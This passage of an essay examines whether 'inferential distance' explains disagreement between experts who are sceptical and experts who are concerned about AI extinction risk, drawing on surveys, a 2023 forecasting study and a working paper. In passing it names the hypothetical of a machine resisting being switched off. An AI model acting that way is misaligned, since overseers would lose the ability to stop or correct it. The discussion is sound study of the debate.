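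His result is consistent with distance causing scepticism, but also with concern causing familiarity. A researcher who already finds the danger plausible has more reason to read about it than one who finds it silly. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares this to philosophy of religion. Most specialists in that field believe in God, but this doesn't show that most philosophers do, because believers are more likely to choose the subject. A third factor could also produce the pattern, such as having colleagues who worry about AI and use the vocabulary.

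Recognising a term is also a rough measure of understanding. Someone may have worked out that a machine could resist being switched off without ever hearing the phrase "instrumental convergence". In Field's results, 78% thought researchers should be concerned and only 21% knew the term, so at least 57% held that view without knowing the term. An experiment could separate the explanations by teaching the concepts to a random half of a group of sceptical experts and later asking the whole group about the risk.

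### When distance becomes an excuse

A speaker who says that a critic hasn't understood the argument yet can always point to more reading, such as blog posts after the book and years of discussion after those. If the speaker accepts only agreement as a sign of understanding, no critic can refute the claim that inferential distance explains the disagreement. A believer could defend astrology against its critics in the same way.

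Believers can reasonably reply that eighty hours is too little time to judge a difficult argument, since nobody would treat a physics student's doubts after two weeks as evidence against quantum mechanics. But a critic's failure to be persuaded counts for more here, because people who warn about extinction have much less to show an outsider than physicists do, and so depend more on the argument itself. Physicists can point to lasers and computer chips, which work whether or not the student follows the theory.

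Sceptics can make the same excuse. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought the concerned participants spent too much time among people who agreed with them. Superforecasters could say that anyone who hasn't had hundreds of predictions scored doesn't understand how often plausible stories turn out to be wrong. They might be right. The concerned participants also spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics did.

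The claim that inferential distance explains a critic's disagreement is useful only if evidence could count against it. Anyone who makes this claim should say in advance which step the critic is missing and roughly how far the critic's estimate should move on learning it. If the critic can then explain the step in a way that its supporters accept, and still gives much the same estimate, distance is a poor explanation. This seems to be true of most of the sceptics in the 2023 study, and of the self-described experts at Soares's Harvard lecture who kept their answers. But someone who asks why nobody would switch the machine off, hears the usual answer, and then raises their estimate from 1% to 5% was probably missing a step.

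Whether an explanation resolves a disagreement can also depend on what kind of premise the critic disputes. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An explanation can quickly clear up a disagreement about what "superintelligence" means. It may do nothing for a disagreement about whether societies notice new dangers in time, because both people may already understand that question, and explaining again how AI systems are trained doesn't address it.
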